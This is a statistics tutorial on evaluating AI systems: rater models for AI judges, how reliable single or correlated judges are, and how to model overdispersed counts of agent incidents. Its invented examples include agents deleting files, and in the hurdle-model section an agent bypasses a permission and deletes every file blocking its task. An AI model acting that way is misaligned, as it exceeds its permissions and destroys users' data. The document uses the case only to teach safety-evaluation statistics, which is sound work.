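The Rasch equation has no interactions, and its advocates oppose adding them. If two comments have scores θ₁ and θ₂, their log-odds differ by θ₁ − θ₂ for any rater and any question, because severity and difficulty cancel. The comparison therefore does not depend on who did the rating, a property called invariance. Adding a favouritism term makes the difference between two systems vary from rater to rater.

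In the Rasch tradition, which Sachdeva and Boudol follow, the data must fit the model. If the fit is poor, the analyst may rewrite a question, merge responses or reconsider a rater, but never adds terms to the model. Dubois and colleagues instead fit several models, compare how well each would predict new grades, and keep an interaction if it improves the predictions.

The Rasch position guards against adding terms until the model fits well even though raters do not understand the rubric, in which case nobody will fix the rubric. But favouritism affects the grades even if the model has no term for it, and omitting that term makes the standard error for the gap between systems too small. Dropping every question or rater that misfits can also leave a scale that measures something narrower than the evaluator intended.

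The hate speech results are awkward for a strict Rasch position. Invariance clearly failed for the AI raters, and Sachdeva and Boudol measured the failure by adding the interactions that the basic model excludes. They treat these interactions as diagnostics, so the dispute is largely about what to do after finding one. In a pilot study, an evaluator can still revise the rubric and should do so. After the final grades are in, it is more honest to model the disagreement than to assume it doesn't exist.

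### Why more prompts cannot make up for a single judge

Favouritism also limits how reliable a benchmark can be. Anand measured this limit with generalizability theory, a method from educational testing that splits score variance by source and predicts how reliable other designs would be. The data were 350,000 judgments by nine AI judges, who graded each answer three times on a scale from 0 to 5. The answers came from 42 systems (14 LLMs with three prompt configurations each), and the prompts came from three public benchmarks and a fourth set that Anand had chosen to tell systems apart.

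Each score is the sum of an overall average, effects for the system, the prompt and the judge, and their interactions. When all systems share the same prompts and judges, severity and prompt difficulty cancel from any comparison. The error variance of a system's average score, relative to other systems, is then

σ²_δ = σ²_sp/n_p + σ²_sj/n_j + σ²_spj/(n_p n_j) + σ²_e/(n_p n_j n_r)

with s for system, p for prompt, j for judge, e for random inconsistency and n_r for the number of repeats. The term σ²_sj covers any tendency of a judge to rate particular systems higher than other judges do, whether from bias or from a difference in taste. Reliability is σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_δ), the share of the variance in average scores that comes from lasting differences between systems.

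With one judge and an unlimited number of prompts, every error term vanishes except σ²_sj. Reliability therefore has a ceiling:

σ²_s/(σ²_s + σ²_sj)

More prompts measure one judge's opinion of a system more precisely, but they cannot show whether other judges share it.

On MT-Bench, a benchmark of open-ended conversation prompts, reliability with a single judge had a ceiling of 0.600, below the conventional standard of 0.8. With 30 prompts, reaching 0.8 would take 25 judges. So many are needed because the number of prompts also limits reliability. Anand estimates the system variance at 0.044 and the system-by-prompt variance at 0.286, so with 30 prompts even unlimited judges would give a reliability of only 0.82. By the same formula, about five judges would be enough with the benchmark's full 80 prompts. Anand advises evaluators to add judges before prompts, but on this benchmark they need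 many of both.

The ceiling also depends on which judges are in the panel, so a reliability figure means little unless the evaluator also names them. Anand had included three of the nine judges for testing: a deliberately weak one, an outdated one, and a duplicate that reached the same LLM through another provider. With only the six current judges, MT-Bench's ceiling was 0.798 (95% interval 0.68 to 0.87), and five judges were enough at 30 prompts. The other three sets of prompts all had ceilings above 0.8.

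This analysis treats grades as numbers. Suppose one judge gives systems A and B average grades of 4.0 and 2.0, and another gives them 3.5 and 2.5. The judges may see the same difference in quality and use the scale differently, but the analysis counts the mismatch between their grades as a system-by-judge interaction. An ordinal model with rater-specific cutpoints could attribute the mismatch to the cutpoints instead, so some of the disagreement behind the low ceilings may be about the scale rather than the systems.

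Anand's test of pairwise judging is consistent with this. Four judges chose the better of two answers, one from the system under test and one from a fixed comparison system. The single-judge ceiling rose to 0.986, with an interval from 0.934 to 1. The final analysis included only 11 systems, but the lower end of the interval is above every ceiling Anand measured for graded scores.

Pairwise judging has its own bias, which comes from the order of the answers. A system won 8.6 percentage points more often when its answer came first, and for one system the difference was 25 points. The 8.6-point effect is larger than the median improvement in 53 published win-rate comparisons, which was 7.0 points, so evaluators have to run every comparison in both orders. A pairwise choice also cannot show that both answers are bad, which matters when deciding whether a system is good enough to release.

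### How little three raters reveal about raters in general

Estimating how much raters in general differ is much harder than estimating the severities of three particular raters. Suppose severities are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and we have enough answers to know each rater's severity exactly. If s is the standard deviation of the three severities, then 2s²/σ² follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom. That distribution has 95% of its mass between 0.051 and 7.38, so the 95% interval for σ runs from s√(2/7.38) to s√(2/0.051), or about 0.5s to 6.3s.

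| Raters | Lower limit, as a multiple of the estimate | Upper limit, as a multiple of the estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 6.3 |
| 5 | 0.6 | 2.9 |
| 10 | 0.7 | 1.8 |
| 20 | 0.8 | 1.5 |

With three raters, if the estimated spread in severity is 0.5 on the latent scale, the true spread could be 0.26, which hardly matters, or 3.1, which would exceed most differences between systems. Grading more answers does not help. Kishore (2026), in *How many prompts, models, and runs?*, simulated 7,200 grades by three AI raters on a scale from 0 to 5. The estimated standard deviation between raters was 0.28, with a 95% interval from 0.14 to 2.03. Favouritism is hard to estimate for the same reason, since three raters provide only three estimates of the gap between A and B.

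### Fixed effects, informative priors and human anchors

The simplest way to handle a small number of raters is to give each a fixed effect, as Baek and colleagues did with their four. The model then estimates three severities but not their spread. If it also has fixed favouritism terms, the gap between A and B becomes the average of three rater-specific gaps. The conclusion applies only to those raters. In Kishore's example, treating the three AI raters as fixed raised the reliability from 0.93 to 0.98 without any new data, because their disagreements with other possible raters no longer counted as error. The higher figure is legitimate if the same three raters will do all future grading.

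An analyst who wants to generalize to other raters can add information through a prior. Dubois and colleagues use a half-Cauchy prior for the spread among raters of the same type, which puts about 10% of its probability above 6. That is harmless with many raters, but data from only three raters cannot rule out such large values. A half-normal prior with a scale of 0.5 puts 95% of its probability below 1 and would give a much narrower result.

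The narrower prior must be based on evidence from similar raters. Sunkavalli found that the standard deviation of severity was 8 to 15 times as large among AI judges as among trained human raters, so a prior based on human examiners would be far too narrow for AI judges. Because severity also changes with the rubric, the analyst should refit the model with a wider prior and report whether the conclusion changes.

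With human anchor ratings, people grade a subset of the answers, and the analyst uses their grades to estimate how far each AI judge is from the human standard. In Sunkavalli's study, 30 to 100 anchor essays were enough to remove most of the error that calibration could remove. In the worst case, the share of essays that a judge wrongly failed fell from 56% to 10%. Calibration did not remove each judge's particular disagreements about individual essays.

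Anchors also go out of date. In Sunkavalli's study, replacing a judge with a newer version shifted grades by up to 133 points out of 1,000, but regrading the same 20 essays with both versions was enough to detect four of the five shifts.

Fixed effects are enough to compare A and B in the invented evaluation, but showing that A's answers meet a human standard requires anchors. Without them, a severity shared by all three raters would lower every grade, and the model could not detect it.

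### Why AI judges from one family are not independent raters

A random effect for raters assumes that they are independent draws from a population. Three versions of one LLM share much of their training and are likely to have similar preferences and miss the same flaws, so they resemble one rater grading three times. Their grades will differ little, and the statistical model will underestimate how much raters in general differ. In the extreme case, a duplicate judge in Anand's panel, the disagreement between the two copies was only 1.4% to 5.0% of that between distinct current judges.

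Judges from different families are not independent either. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, tested nine judges from seven families on 1,000 questions about how one sentence relates to another, with the majority view of 100 people as the correct answer. The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.39. Dividing the number of judges by the design effect gives the effective number of independent judges:

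9/(1 + 8 × 0.39) = 2.2

With a correlation of 0.39 between judges, even an unlimited panel would be equivalent to only 1/0.39, or about 2.6, independent judges. When all nine judges agreed, they were wrong 9% of the time, whereas nine independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all be wrong together.

The evidence on whether mixing judges from different model families helps is inconsistent. Anand found that five open-weight judges disagreed 2.17 times as much across families as within them. But Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading judges from different providers, and 0.40 between judges that were all versions of Gemini. A panel of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 was equivalent to about 1.4 independent judges. Combining leading judges with weaker open-weight ones gave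 more independent information. But the three leading judges alone were slightly more accurate on one of the two tests, so independence is only useful if the additional judges are also good.

An analyst can record each judge's family and add a random effect for it, with judges nested in families. This helps when there are many families. With only two or three, the spread between families is as hard to estimate as the spread between three raters, so it is safer to use fixed effects and make a narrower claim.

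No rater term can detect an error that all the judges share, because the model includes it in its estimate of quality. Kishore simulated such an error by making all three AI raters reward longer answers. The average AI grades were highly reliable and passed the usual tests of agreement with human raters. The error appeared only when Kishore subtracted the human grades from the AI grades and compared the difference with answer length. In the invented evaluation, if B writes longer answers than A, three AI judges with this preference would all give B an undeserved advantage. People would have to grade answers from both systems to detect it.

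## Testing whether incident counts vary more than a Poisson model allows

In the invented evaluation, system A acts as an agent in 20 scenarios, with 100 runs of each, and causes 40 incidents in total. That is a rate of 2.0 per 100 runs, and the Poisson formula gives a standard error of √40/20, or 0.32. But the incidents are spread very unevenly. Ten scenarios have none, three have one, two have two, and the other five have 3, 4, 6, 8 and 12.

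### The dispersion ratio

A's counts have a mean of 2, so a Poisson model predicts a variance of 2. Their squared deviations from the mean add to 200, which gives a sample variance of 200/19, or 10.5. The Pearson chi-square is 200/2 = 100, and dividing it by the 19 degrees of freedom gives a dispersion ratio of 5.3. If the counts followed a Poisson distribution, the ratio would exceed 1.6 only about 5% of the time.

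With the observed variance, the standard error is √(10.5/20) = 0.73, more than twice the Poisson figure. The 95% interval for A's rate widens from 1.4–2.6 to about 0.6–3.4 incidents per 100 runs.

Ignoring overdispersion produces false alarms. Suppose two systems have the same true rate, each is tested on its own 20 scenarios, and both have a dispersion ratio of 5.3. A Poisson test with a nominal 5% error rate would then find a difference about 39% of the time. Physicists have the same problem when they test whether a source in the sky is brighter than the background. Babenov and Satunin (2026), in *Bayesian Superiority in On/Off analysis*, simulated backgrounds with no source and found that the false-positive rates of all four of their Poisson-based tests began to rise once the variance exceeded the mean by about 10%.

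The standard error of 0.73 is for new scenarios. For these 20 scenarios, 0.32 is still correct if the extra variation arises only because some scenarios are riskier than others, since a sum of independent Poisson counts with different means is also a Poisson count. If one incident tends to trigger more, 0.32 is too small even for these scenarios.

### A Poisson distribution whose rate varies

Let λ be a scenario's expected number of incidents in 100 runs, and let λ vary between scenarios with mean μ. In a scenario with a known λ, chance contributes the Poisson variance λ, which averages μ over all scenarios. Differences between scenarios contribute the variance of λ itself, so

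Var(Y) = μ + Var(λ)

For system A, this leaves a variance of 10.5 − 2 = 8.5 for differences between scenarios, or a standard deviation of 2.9 around a mean rate of 2.

The equation holds however λ is distributed, but the probability of a particular count depends on the distribution. The usual choice is the gamma distribution, which covers positive values and has a long right tail. A gamma distribution with mean μ and shape k has variance μ²/k, which gives

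Var(Y) = μ + μ²/k

The probability of y incidents is the Poisson probability averaged over all values of λ:

P(y) = ∫ [e^(−λ) λ^y / y!] × [(k/μ)^k λ^(k−1) e^(−kλ/μ) / Γ(k)] dλ

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to fractions. Collecting the terms in λ leaves the integral of λ^(y+k−1) e^(−λ(1+k/μ)), which equals Γ(y+k)/(1+k/μ)^(y+k). The result is the negative binomial distribution:

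P(y) = [Γ(y+k) / (Γ(k) y!)] × (k/(k+μ))^k × (μ/(k+μ))^y

Rates vary a great deal when k is small. As k grows, they vary less and the distribution approaches a Poisson. Setting 2 + 4/k equal to A's variance of 10.5 gives k = 0.47. This estimate uses the method of moments; most software uses maximum likelihood, which can give a somewhat different value. Some programs report 1/k instead of k, so a large number can mean either a lot of overdispersion or almost none.

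A Poisson mixed model with a normal random effect for each scenario is very similar, but its rates follow a lognormal distribution instead of a gamma because the random effect acts on the logarithm of the rate. *Lognormal and Gamma Mixed Negative Binomial Regression* (2012) shows that either distribution can account for overdispersion.

### Accidents in munitions factories

This use of the negative binomial goes back to studies of accidents in British munitions factories during the First World War. According to *Hilda Mary Woods and the negative binomial distribution* (Cortina Borja, 2021), Woods collected the accident records and was the first to analyse them. Cortina Borja finds the derivation in her 1919 report with the epidemiologist Major Greenwood clearer than the famous later one in *An Inquiry into the Nature of Frequency Distributions Representative of Multiple Happenings* (Greenwood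 and Yule, 1920). Greenwood and Yule wanted to know whether repeated accidents were evidence that some workers were more at risk than others, or whether chance alone could explain them.

Their data included 647 women who worked on six-inch shells for five weeks. Of these, 447 had no accidents and 26 had three or more. A Poisson distribution with the same mean predicts 406 and 8 women in these two groups, and the negative binomial predicts 442 and 21. Although the variance was only about 1.5 times the mean, the Poisson distribution underestimated the number of women with three or more accidents by a factor of three.

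Greenwood and Yule admitted that they chose the gamma distribution for convenience and that no objective evidence favoured it over other skewed curves. The gamma, which turns the Poisson into a negative binomial, has held up fairly well. When Cortina Borja fitted three distributions to the accidents of 198 machinists over six months, the chi-square for misfit was 34.9 for the Poisson, 7.1 for the negative binomial and 14.0 for the Sichel distribution, which allows a longer tail.

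Greenwood and Yule also considered a second explanation, in which everyone starts with the same risk and having an accident changes a person's risk of having another. They expected both processes to operate in reality, but found their formula for the second too laborious for practical use. Later work showed that the counts also follow a negative binomial distribution if each accident raises the rate by a fixed amount. A good negative binomial fit therefore cannot show that scenarios differ in risk, because incidents that trigger more incidents can produce the same distribution of counts.

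### Observed and expected frequencies

Comparing observed with expected frequencies, as Greenwood and Yule did, is still one of the most useful checks. For system A, this comparison gives the following numbers of scenarios.

| Incidents in a scenario | Observed | Poisson | Negative binomial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 2.7 | 9.2 |
| 1 | 3 | 5.4 | 3.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 5.4 | 2.1 |
| 3–4 | 2 | 5.4 | 2.4 |
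| 5 or more | 3 | 1.1 | 2.9 |

Ten scenarios can finish without incidents even if every scenario has some risk. Ten or more zeros would occur in about 44% of evaluations under the negative binomial model, compared with about one in 10,000 under the Poisson model. When k is below 1, the gamma distribution peaks at zero, so many scenarios have a rate so low that 100 runs will usually produce no incidents. A lognormal distribution with the same mean and variance predicts about seven zeros, so ten would not be surprising there either.

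Sometimes surplus zeros explain all of the overdispersion. *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024), a statistics textbook, analyses weekly gym visits by employees, most of whom never went. Once its model had a separate process for zeros, allowing for further overdispersion did not improve the fit. No employee had more than five visits in a week, so the counts had no long tail. A has a long tail as well as many zeros, and the negative binomial accounts for both with one extra parameter.

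### Finding the cause of a high ratio

The dispersion ratio measures how badly the Poisson model fits but not why. There are at least six possible causes.

| Possible cause | Check |
|---|---|
| Scenarios differ in risk | Calculate the ratio from individual runs within each scenario; it should be near 1 |
| One incident triggers others | See whether incidents bunch within runs and follow each other closely in the logs |
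| The model omits a predictor | Add a predictor chosen in advance and see whether the ratio falls |
| Exposure is unequal | Compare rates per run or per hour instead of counts |
| A few counts are outliers | Read the logs behind the largest counts and refit without them |
| The formula for the mean is wrong | Plot the residuals against each predictor and look for a curve |

Data from individual runs, unlike scenario totals, can separate the first two causes. In the scenario with 12 incidents in 100 runs, we would expect fewer than one run to have two or more incidents if they occurred independently at a constant rate. If the 12 incidents came from three runs with four each, the variance between runs would be 3.9 times the mean, which suggests that incidents trigger others. This is not conclusive, because those three runs might have been riskier from the start, for example if the agent had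 chosen a more drastic plan. The logs may distinguish these explanations if they show the agent deleting files while trying to repair an earlier deletion.

Omitted predictors can account for a large part of the ratio. Suppose the five scenarios with three or more incidents were the only ones in which the agent had administrator rights. Giving those five their own mean would reduce the ratio from 5.3 to 1.4. But the analyst has to choose the predictor before seeing the counts, because any label that happened to apply to only those five scenarios would reduce the ratio just as much.

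Unequal exposure can create overdispersion even when all scenarios have the same risk. If half of the scenarios had 50 runs and the other half 150, all at A's average rate, the expected counts would be 1 and 3 and the ratio would be about 1.5. The next section explains how to correct for this by modeling the rate instead of the count.

A single outlier does not explain A's ratio. Without the scenario that had 12 incidents, the mean falls to 1.5 and the ratio to 3.6, still far above 1. Whether 12 is an outlier also depends on the model. A scenario has about one chance in 700,000 of reaching 12 incidents under the Poisson model, but one in 42 under the fitted negative binomial, which makes one such count among 20 scenarios unsurprising. The logs are still worth reading, in case the software recorded one deletion several times.

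A wrong formula for the mean is easy to mistake for random variation. If incident counts level off after an agent has handled a few hundred files, but the formula has them rising steadily, the predictions will be too low for medium-sized tasks and too high for large ones. Allowing a curved relationship between file numbers and incidents would remove this error, whereas switching to a negative binomial model with the same formula would treat it as noise.

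### Why the ratio misleads when means are small

Under a negative binomial model, the expected dispersion ratio is (μ + μ²/k)/μ, or 1 + μ/k, so it depends on the mean as well as how much the rates vary. With k = 0.47, the ratio is 5.3 at a mean of 2 but only 1.04 at a mean of 0.02.

An analyst can run into this problem by calculating the ratio from individual runs instead of scenario totals. A's 40 incidents occurred in 2,000 runs, a mean of 0.02 per run. If no run had more than one incident, the ratio is 0.98, which looks like a close Poisson fit. The scenarios still differ as much as before, but the test cannot detect this unless the analyst first adds up the incidents in each scenario. Single pass/fail attempts cannot reveal overdispersion for much the same reason.

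Small means can also inflate the ratio. If a model predicts 0.01 incidents for a scenario and one occurs, that scenario adds (1 − 0.01)²/0.01 = 98 to the chi-square, nearly as much as A's 20 scenarios combined. A high ratio may therefore come from one unlikely but harmless event. Listing each scenario's contribution to the chi-square will show whether this has happened.

### Simulated residuals

The ratio is also less reliable in mixed-effects models, because it is unclear how many degrees of freedom the random effects use up. The documentation for *testDispersion*, a function in the R model-checking package DHARMa, warns that the Pearson test is biased towards underdispersion in such models, and that the bias grows with the number of groups. A low ratio may therefore be an artefact, though a high one still suggests overdispersion. For models with random effects, Theoretical Ecology's *Testing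 for under-/overdispersion in GLMs/GLMMs with DHARMa* recommends using the Pearson test only to look for overdispersion.

Simulation avoids the need to count degrees of freedom:

1. Fit the model to the data.
2. Use the fitted model to generate perhaps a thousand artificial datasets of the same size, drawing new random effects each time.
3. Compare the variance of the real data around the model's predictions with the variances in the artificial datasets.
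4. For each real count, calculate the share of its simulated values that are smaller, breaking ties at random. These shares are the simulated residuals, and they should be spread evenly between 0 and 1 if the model is right.

Residuals that cluster near both 0 and 1 indicate overdispersion, and those that cluster in the middle, underdispersion. The same simulated datasets can show whether the model predicts the right number of zeros or a large enough maximum. Another R tool, easystats' *check overdispersion*, now uses simulated residuals by default for mixed models.

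A model usually fits the data used to estimate it more closely than it would fit new data. Greenwood and Yule gave an example with 10,000 counts. The p-value for the fit was 0.32 against a Poisson distribution with a mean of 0.1 fixed in advance, but it rose above 0.9 when they estimated the mean from the same counts. DHARMa can refit the model to every artificial dataset, so that each one is also compared with a model estimated from it, but this is slow for large mixed models.

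### Counts that vary too little

Counts are underdispersed when their variance is below that of the assumed distribution. One cause is an upper limit on the count. Greenwood and Yule noted that a binomial count always has a variance below its mean, since np(1−p) is less than np. If evaluators stop each run at the first incident, no run can have more than one, and its count has variance p(1−p) instead of the p that a Poisson model with the same mean assumes. Regular behaviour can also cause underdispersion, as when a system nearly always lists five examples and its counts have almost no variance.

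The same data can be underdispersed at one level and overdispersed at another. *The Dice Roll Method* (Żatuchin, 2026) analysed how many brands three AI systems recommended when each answered 250 questions five times. Among repeated answers to one question, the ratio of variance to mean averaged 0.17 to 0.31, depending on the system. Across all questions it was 1.40 to 1.54, because some questions elicit more brands than others.

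The software counted only brands on a list of 50, but this limit alone cannot explain such low ratios. The answers named about three listed brands on average. If all 50 had the same chance of appearing independently, the ratio would be 0.94, and if only ten were relevant to a question, it would be about 0.7. We would expect a ratio near 0.25 if each answer drew on about four brands that each had a 75% chance of appearing. The systems probably named mostly the same brands each time.

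These figures come from a corrected version of the paper. Żatuchin found that some results in the first version came from synthetic data or from a field that counted the word "research", and replaced or withdrew them. Żatuchin is chief executive of Rankfor.AI, which uses the method in a commercial product. The brand data come from Żatuchin's earlier studies. The pattern is plausible, but it needs confirmation from independent data.

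The counting method can also change the ratio. In a smaller set of gift recommendations from Gemini, the ratio within repeated prompts was 0.94 when software matched words against a dictionary of brands, and 2.37 when AI systems extracted the brands from the same answers. Nobody had checked either method against human labels. An evaluator who counts incidents with an AI judge could face the same problem, so checking a sample by hand is worthwhile before interpreting the ratio.

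Żatuchin recommends a negative binomial mixed model for brand counts. Its random effects can account for differences between questions, but a negative binomial distribution cannot have a variance below its mean. With counts this regular, k would become very large, so the model would behave like a Poisson model and overstate the noise in repeated answers. Analysts often ignore underdispersion because doing so makes their conclusions more cautious, but it can also hide real differences.

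### Quasi-Poisson, robust errors and the negative binomial

*Disease Mapping via Negative Binomial Regression M-quantiles* (2013) lists three ways to deal with overdispersed counts. The quasi-Poisson method keeps the Poisson estimates and multiplies their standard errors by √φ, where φ is the dispersion ratio. Robust standard errors also leave the estimates unchanged, but are calculated from the observed deviations instead of an assumed variance. The third method replaces the Poisson distribution with a negative binomial distribution.

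| Method | Variance | Can it change the estimates? | Does it give the probability of each count? | Can it handle underdispersion? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quasi-Poisson | φμ | No | No | Yes |
| Robust errors | Taken from the data | No | No | Yes |
| Negative binomial | μ + μ²/k | Yes | Yes | No |

The choice of method hardly affects the standard error of A's average rate. The quasi-Poisson method gives 0.32 × √5.3 = 0.73, the negative binomial with k = 0.47 gives the same, and the basic robust formula gives √200/20 = 0.71. *Prediction intervals for overdispersed Poisson data* (2024) explains why the first two agree. When all clusters have the same expected count, 1 + μ/k is constant and serves as φ.

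The quasi-Poisson and negative binomial models imply different variances when expected counts differ between scenarios. For a scenario with an expected count of 20, the quasi-Poisson variance is 105 and the negative binomial variance is 873. For an expected count of 0.2, they are 1.05 and 0.29. The negative binomial model therefore gives less weight to scenarios with high expected counts, so its estimate of the difference between two systems can differ from the Poisson estimate. It is the better choice if scenarios have a multiplicative effect on the incident rate, so that one might be three times as risky as another. A plot of squared residuals against predicted counts helps to choose between the models, because the variance should rise in a straight line under quasi-Poisson and curve upwards under the negative binomial.

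Robust standard errors make the fewest assumptions, but they must be clustered by scenario. Computing them as though A's 2,000 runs were independent gives a standard error of 0.31 per 100 runs, no better than the Poisson figure. Clustering by scenario raises it to 0.71. In the gym data, clustering by employee likewise gave much wider intervals than treating every week as independent. As with pass rates, clustered intervals can still be too narrow when there are few clusters.

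Modest overdispersion can change a conclusion. In *Evidence synthesis for count distributions based on heterogeneous and incomplete aggregated data* (2013), the 95% interval for an event rate excluded 1 under a Poisson model (0.79 to 0.99) but not under a negative binomial model (0.80 to 1.07).

Robust standard errors or a quasi-Poisson model are enough for reporting an average rate. A negative binomial model is more useful for predicting how often a new scenario will produce no incidents or more than ten, and it combines easily with random effects. *It's Complicated* (2026), a study of AI feedback in a programming course, used this model with random effects for students and exercises to model how many attempts students needed.

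Some analysts choose the negative binomial without measuring overdispersion first. *Artificial Impressions* (2025) did so when comparing how many hedging terms LLMs used, to avoid assuming that the variance equals the mean. The paper gives average counts of 0.60 to 1.18 but no variances, so readers cannot tell whether the choice mattered. The precaution is sensible because the negative binomial reduces to a Poisson when there is no extra variation. Still, reporting k or the dispersion ratio takes one more line and helps others plan how many scenarios they need.

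## Modelling incident rates with exposure, shared scenarios and many zeros

System A caused 40 incidents in its 2,000 runs. Suppose system B caused 60 in 2,000 runs of the same 20 scenarios, so its rate is 1.5 times A's. How strongly this suggests that B is riskier depends on why incidents cluster in a few scenarios. The clustering largely cancels out of the comparison if those scenarios are dangerous for any agent, but not if each system is prone to incidents in different scenarios.

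### Exposure as an offset

For system i in scenario j, a count model for both systems is

incidents ~ NegBin(μ_ij, k)

ln μ_ij = ln E_ij + β₀ + βx_i + u_j + w_ij

NegBin is the negative binomial distribution, E_ij is the exposure, and x_i and u_j are defined as in the earlier models. Each pairing of system and scenario has its own random effect w_ij, so B can do unusually badly in a scenario that A handles well.

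The term ln E_ij is an offset, a predictor whose coefficient the analyst sets to 1 instead of estimating. Subtracting it from both sides leaves ln(μ_ij/E_ij), the log of the incident rate. At the same rate, a scenario with 150 runs has three times the expected count of one with 50. If the analyst instead divided the counts by exposure before fitting, the model would treat no incidents in 10 runs the same as no incidents in 1,000.

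The result can depend on whether exposure is measured in runs or hours. If A and B have the same number of incidents per hour but B's runs last 1.5 times as long, B has 1.5 times as many incidents per run. A company that gives its agents a fixed list of tasks should count runs, and one that keeps them working around the clock should count hours. An analyst can also estimate the coefficient of ln E_ij, rather than fix it at 1, to check whether incidents grow in proportion to exposure. A value well below 1 for hours could mean that most incidents happen early in a run.

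The coefficient β is ln 1.5, or 0.41. Averaging over scenarios leaves the ratio of the two systems' rates at 1.5, because a dangerous scenario multiplies both rates by the same factor. In the logistic model, by contrast, averaging over tasks shrank the difference between systems.

### Gamma or lognormal variation

The alternative to the negative binomial mentioned earlier, a Poisson model with a normal random effect on the log rate, is called a Poisson-lognormal model. If each row's random effect has variance σ², the variance of a count is

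μ + μ²(e^(σ²) − 1)

This equals the negative binomial variance when 1/k = e^(σ²) − 1. For A's counts, k = 0.47 corresponds to σ² = 1.14. The average rate in the Poisson-lognormal model is then e^(σ²/2) = 1.8 times the rate in a typical scenario, so A's average of 2.0 incidents per 100 runs corresponds to only 1.1 in a typical scenario.

The models differ most in the extremes. The negative binomial, which assumes gamma-distributed rates, predicts more scenarios with almost no risk, while the Poisson-lognormal predicts more with very many incidents. With A's mean and variance, a new scenario has about one chance in 240,000 of producing 50 or more incidents under the negative binomial, but one in 4,500 under the Poisson-lognormal. Twenty scenarios are too few to show which is right. Either model is adequate for comparing average rates, but a worst-case forecast depends heavily on the assumed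 distribution of rates, which the data barely test.

### When two terms describe the same variation

If the table has one total for each pairing of system and scenario, w_ij and k both describe variation between rows. With both in the model, the variance of a count is

μ + μ²[(1 + 1/k)e^(σ²) − 1]

where σ² is now the variance of w_ij and μ is the mean count. Many combinations give the same result. A variance of 10.5 at a mean of 2 could come from k = 0.47 with no random effect, from σ² = 1.14 with no gamma variation, or from k = 1 with σ² = 0.45. Only the shape of the distribution distinguishes them, and it takes a great deal of data to estimate that. The software may fail to converge, or it may attribute all the variation to one term more or less arbitrarily.

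| Rows in the table | Scenario effect u_j | Pairing effect w_ij | Dispersion k |
|---|---|---|---|
| One system, one total per scenario | Duplicates k | Not applicable | Differences between scenarios |
| Two systems, one total per pairing | Risk that the systems share | Duplicates k | Differences between pairings |
| Two systems, one row per run | Risk that the systems share | Lasting differences between pairings | Bunching of incidents within runs |

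If the data are totals, the analyst should drop either w_ij or the gamma variation. With data from individual runs, the analyst can keep both if enough runs have more than one incident.

### Zero-inflated and hurdle models

In ten of the 20 scenarios, A caused no incidents, so an analyst might want a model that accounts for zeros separately. The two common types of such model describe different processes.

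A zero-inflated model assumes that some scenarios cannot produce an incident at all. With probability π a scenario is immune, and otherwise its count follows a Poisson or negative binomial distribution. The Poisson version gives

P(0) = π + (1 − π)e^(−μ)

This would make sense if the agent had no permission to delete files in some scenarios, or if a software fault ended some tests before the agent could act. If the logs record which runs were affected, it is better to remove those runs from the exposure.

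A hurdle model assumes that every scenario can produce an incident, but that the first incident has a different cause from later ones. One equation gives the probability of at least one incident, and another gives the number of incidents once there is one. For example, an agent might rarely bypass a permission, but when it does, delete every file that blocks its task. This usually happens within a run, so it is natural to fit a hurdle model to data with one row per run.

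Fitting a zero-inflated Poisson model to A's totals gives π = 0.49 and μ = 3.9, so about half the scenarios would be immune. A hurdle Poisson model fits equally well, because both models match the number of zeros and use the same distribution for the nonzero totals. Choosing between them therefore requires knowledge of the scenarios themselves.

Neither model fits the counts in the other ten scenarios, which have a variance of 13.3, while the models predict 3.7. The ordinary negative binomial already fits both the zeros and the long tail, so there is no reason here to add a separate process for zeros.

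Excess zeros may also come from a difference the analyst already knows about. In one of Żatuchin's datasets, Gemini named about 12 brands per answer to a gift question, while two other systems named almost none. Pooling the three would produce far too many zeros for a Poisson model, but a fixed effect for the system would explain them.

Zero-inflated models also make comparisons harder to read. Suppose 51% of scenarios are at risk with A and 77% with B, and both average 3.9 incidents in those scenarios. B's overall rate is then 1.5 times A's, but the coefficient comparing them in the count part is zero. An analyst who reports only that coefficient would miss the whole difference, so the report should give the overall rate, (1 − π)μ, for each system.

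### Comparing 40 incidents with 60

The simplest test treats both totals as Poisson counts. Their difference is 20 and its standard error is √(40 + 60) = 10, so z is 2.0, just past the usual threshold of 1.96. If both systems have a dispersion ratio of 5.3, the standard error grows by a factor of √5.3, or about 2.3, and z falls to 0.9.

The second calculation would be right if each system had its own scenarios. With shared scenarios it can be far too cautious, because it counts the differences between scenarios as noise even when they affect both systems equally. Suppose A's count in scenario j is Poisson with mean λ_j and B's is Poisson with mean rλ_j. Given that an incident occurred in that scenario, the probability that B caused it is

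rλ_j/(λ_j + rλ_j) = r/(1 + r)

The scenario's own risk λ_j cancels. If the systems are equally risky, B should cause about half of the 100 incidents, however unevenly the incidents are spread across scenarios, with a standard deviation of √(100 × 0.5 × 0.5) = 5. B caused 60, so z is again 2.0. The exact binomial test gives p = 0.057 and a 95% interval for r of 0.99 to 2.30, so the evidence is borderline.

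The gain depends on B's true rate being the same multiple of A's in every scenario. If the multiple varies, incidents from the same scenario tend to come from the same system, and B's share of the total varies more than the binomial formula allows. The variance grows by the factor

1 + (Σn_j²/Σn_j − 1)ρ

where n_j is the number of incidents in scenario j from both systems together, and ρ is the correlation between two incidents from one scenario in whether B caused them. This is the design effect for clusters of unequal size.

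If the 100 incidents follow the same pattern as A's 40, one scenario has 30 of them and Σn_j²/Σn_j is 17.5. A ρ of 0.1 then multiplies the variance by 2.65. At that ρ, the ratio of B's rate to A's typically varies by a factor of about 1.9 in either direction. A ρ of 0.26 is enough to cancel the whole gain.

| Assumption | z |
|---|---|
| Incidents are independent and all scenarios equally risky | 2.0 |
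| Each system has its own scenarios, with dispersion 5.3 | 0.9 |
| Shared scenarios, and B's rate is always the same multiple of A's | 2.0 |
| Shared scenarios, and the multiple varies with ρ = 0.1 | 1.2 |
| Shared scenarios, and the multiple varies with ρ = 0.26 | 0.9 |

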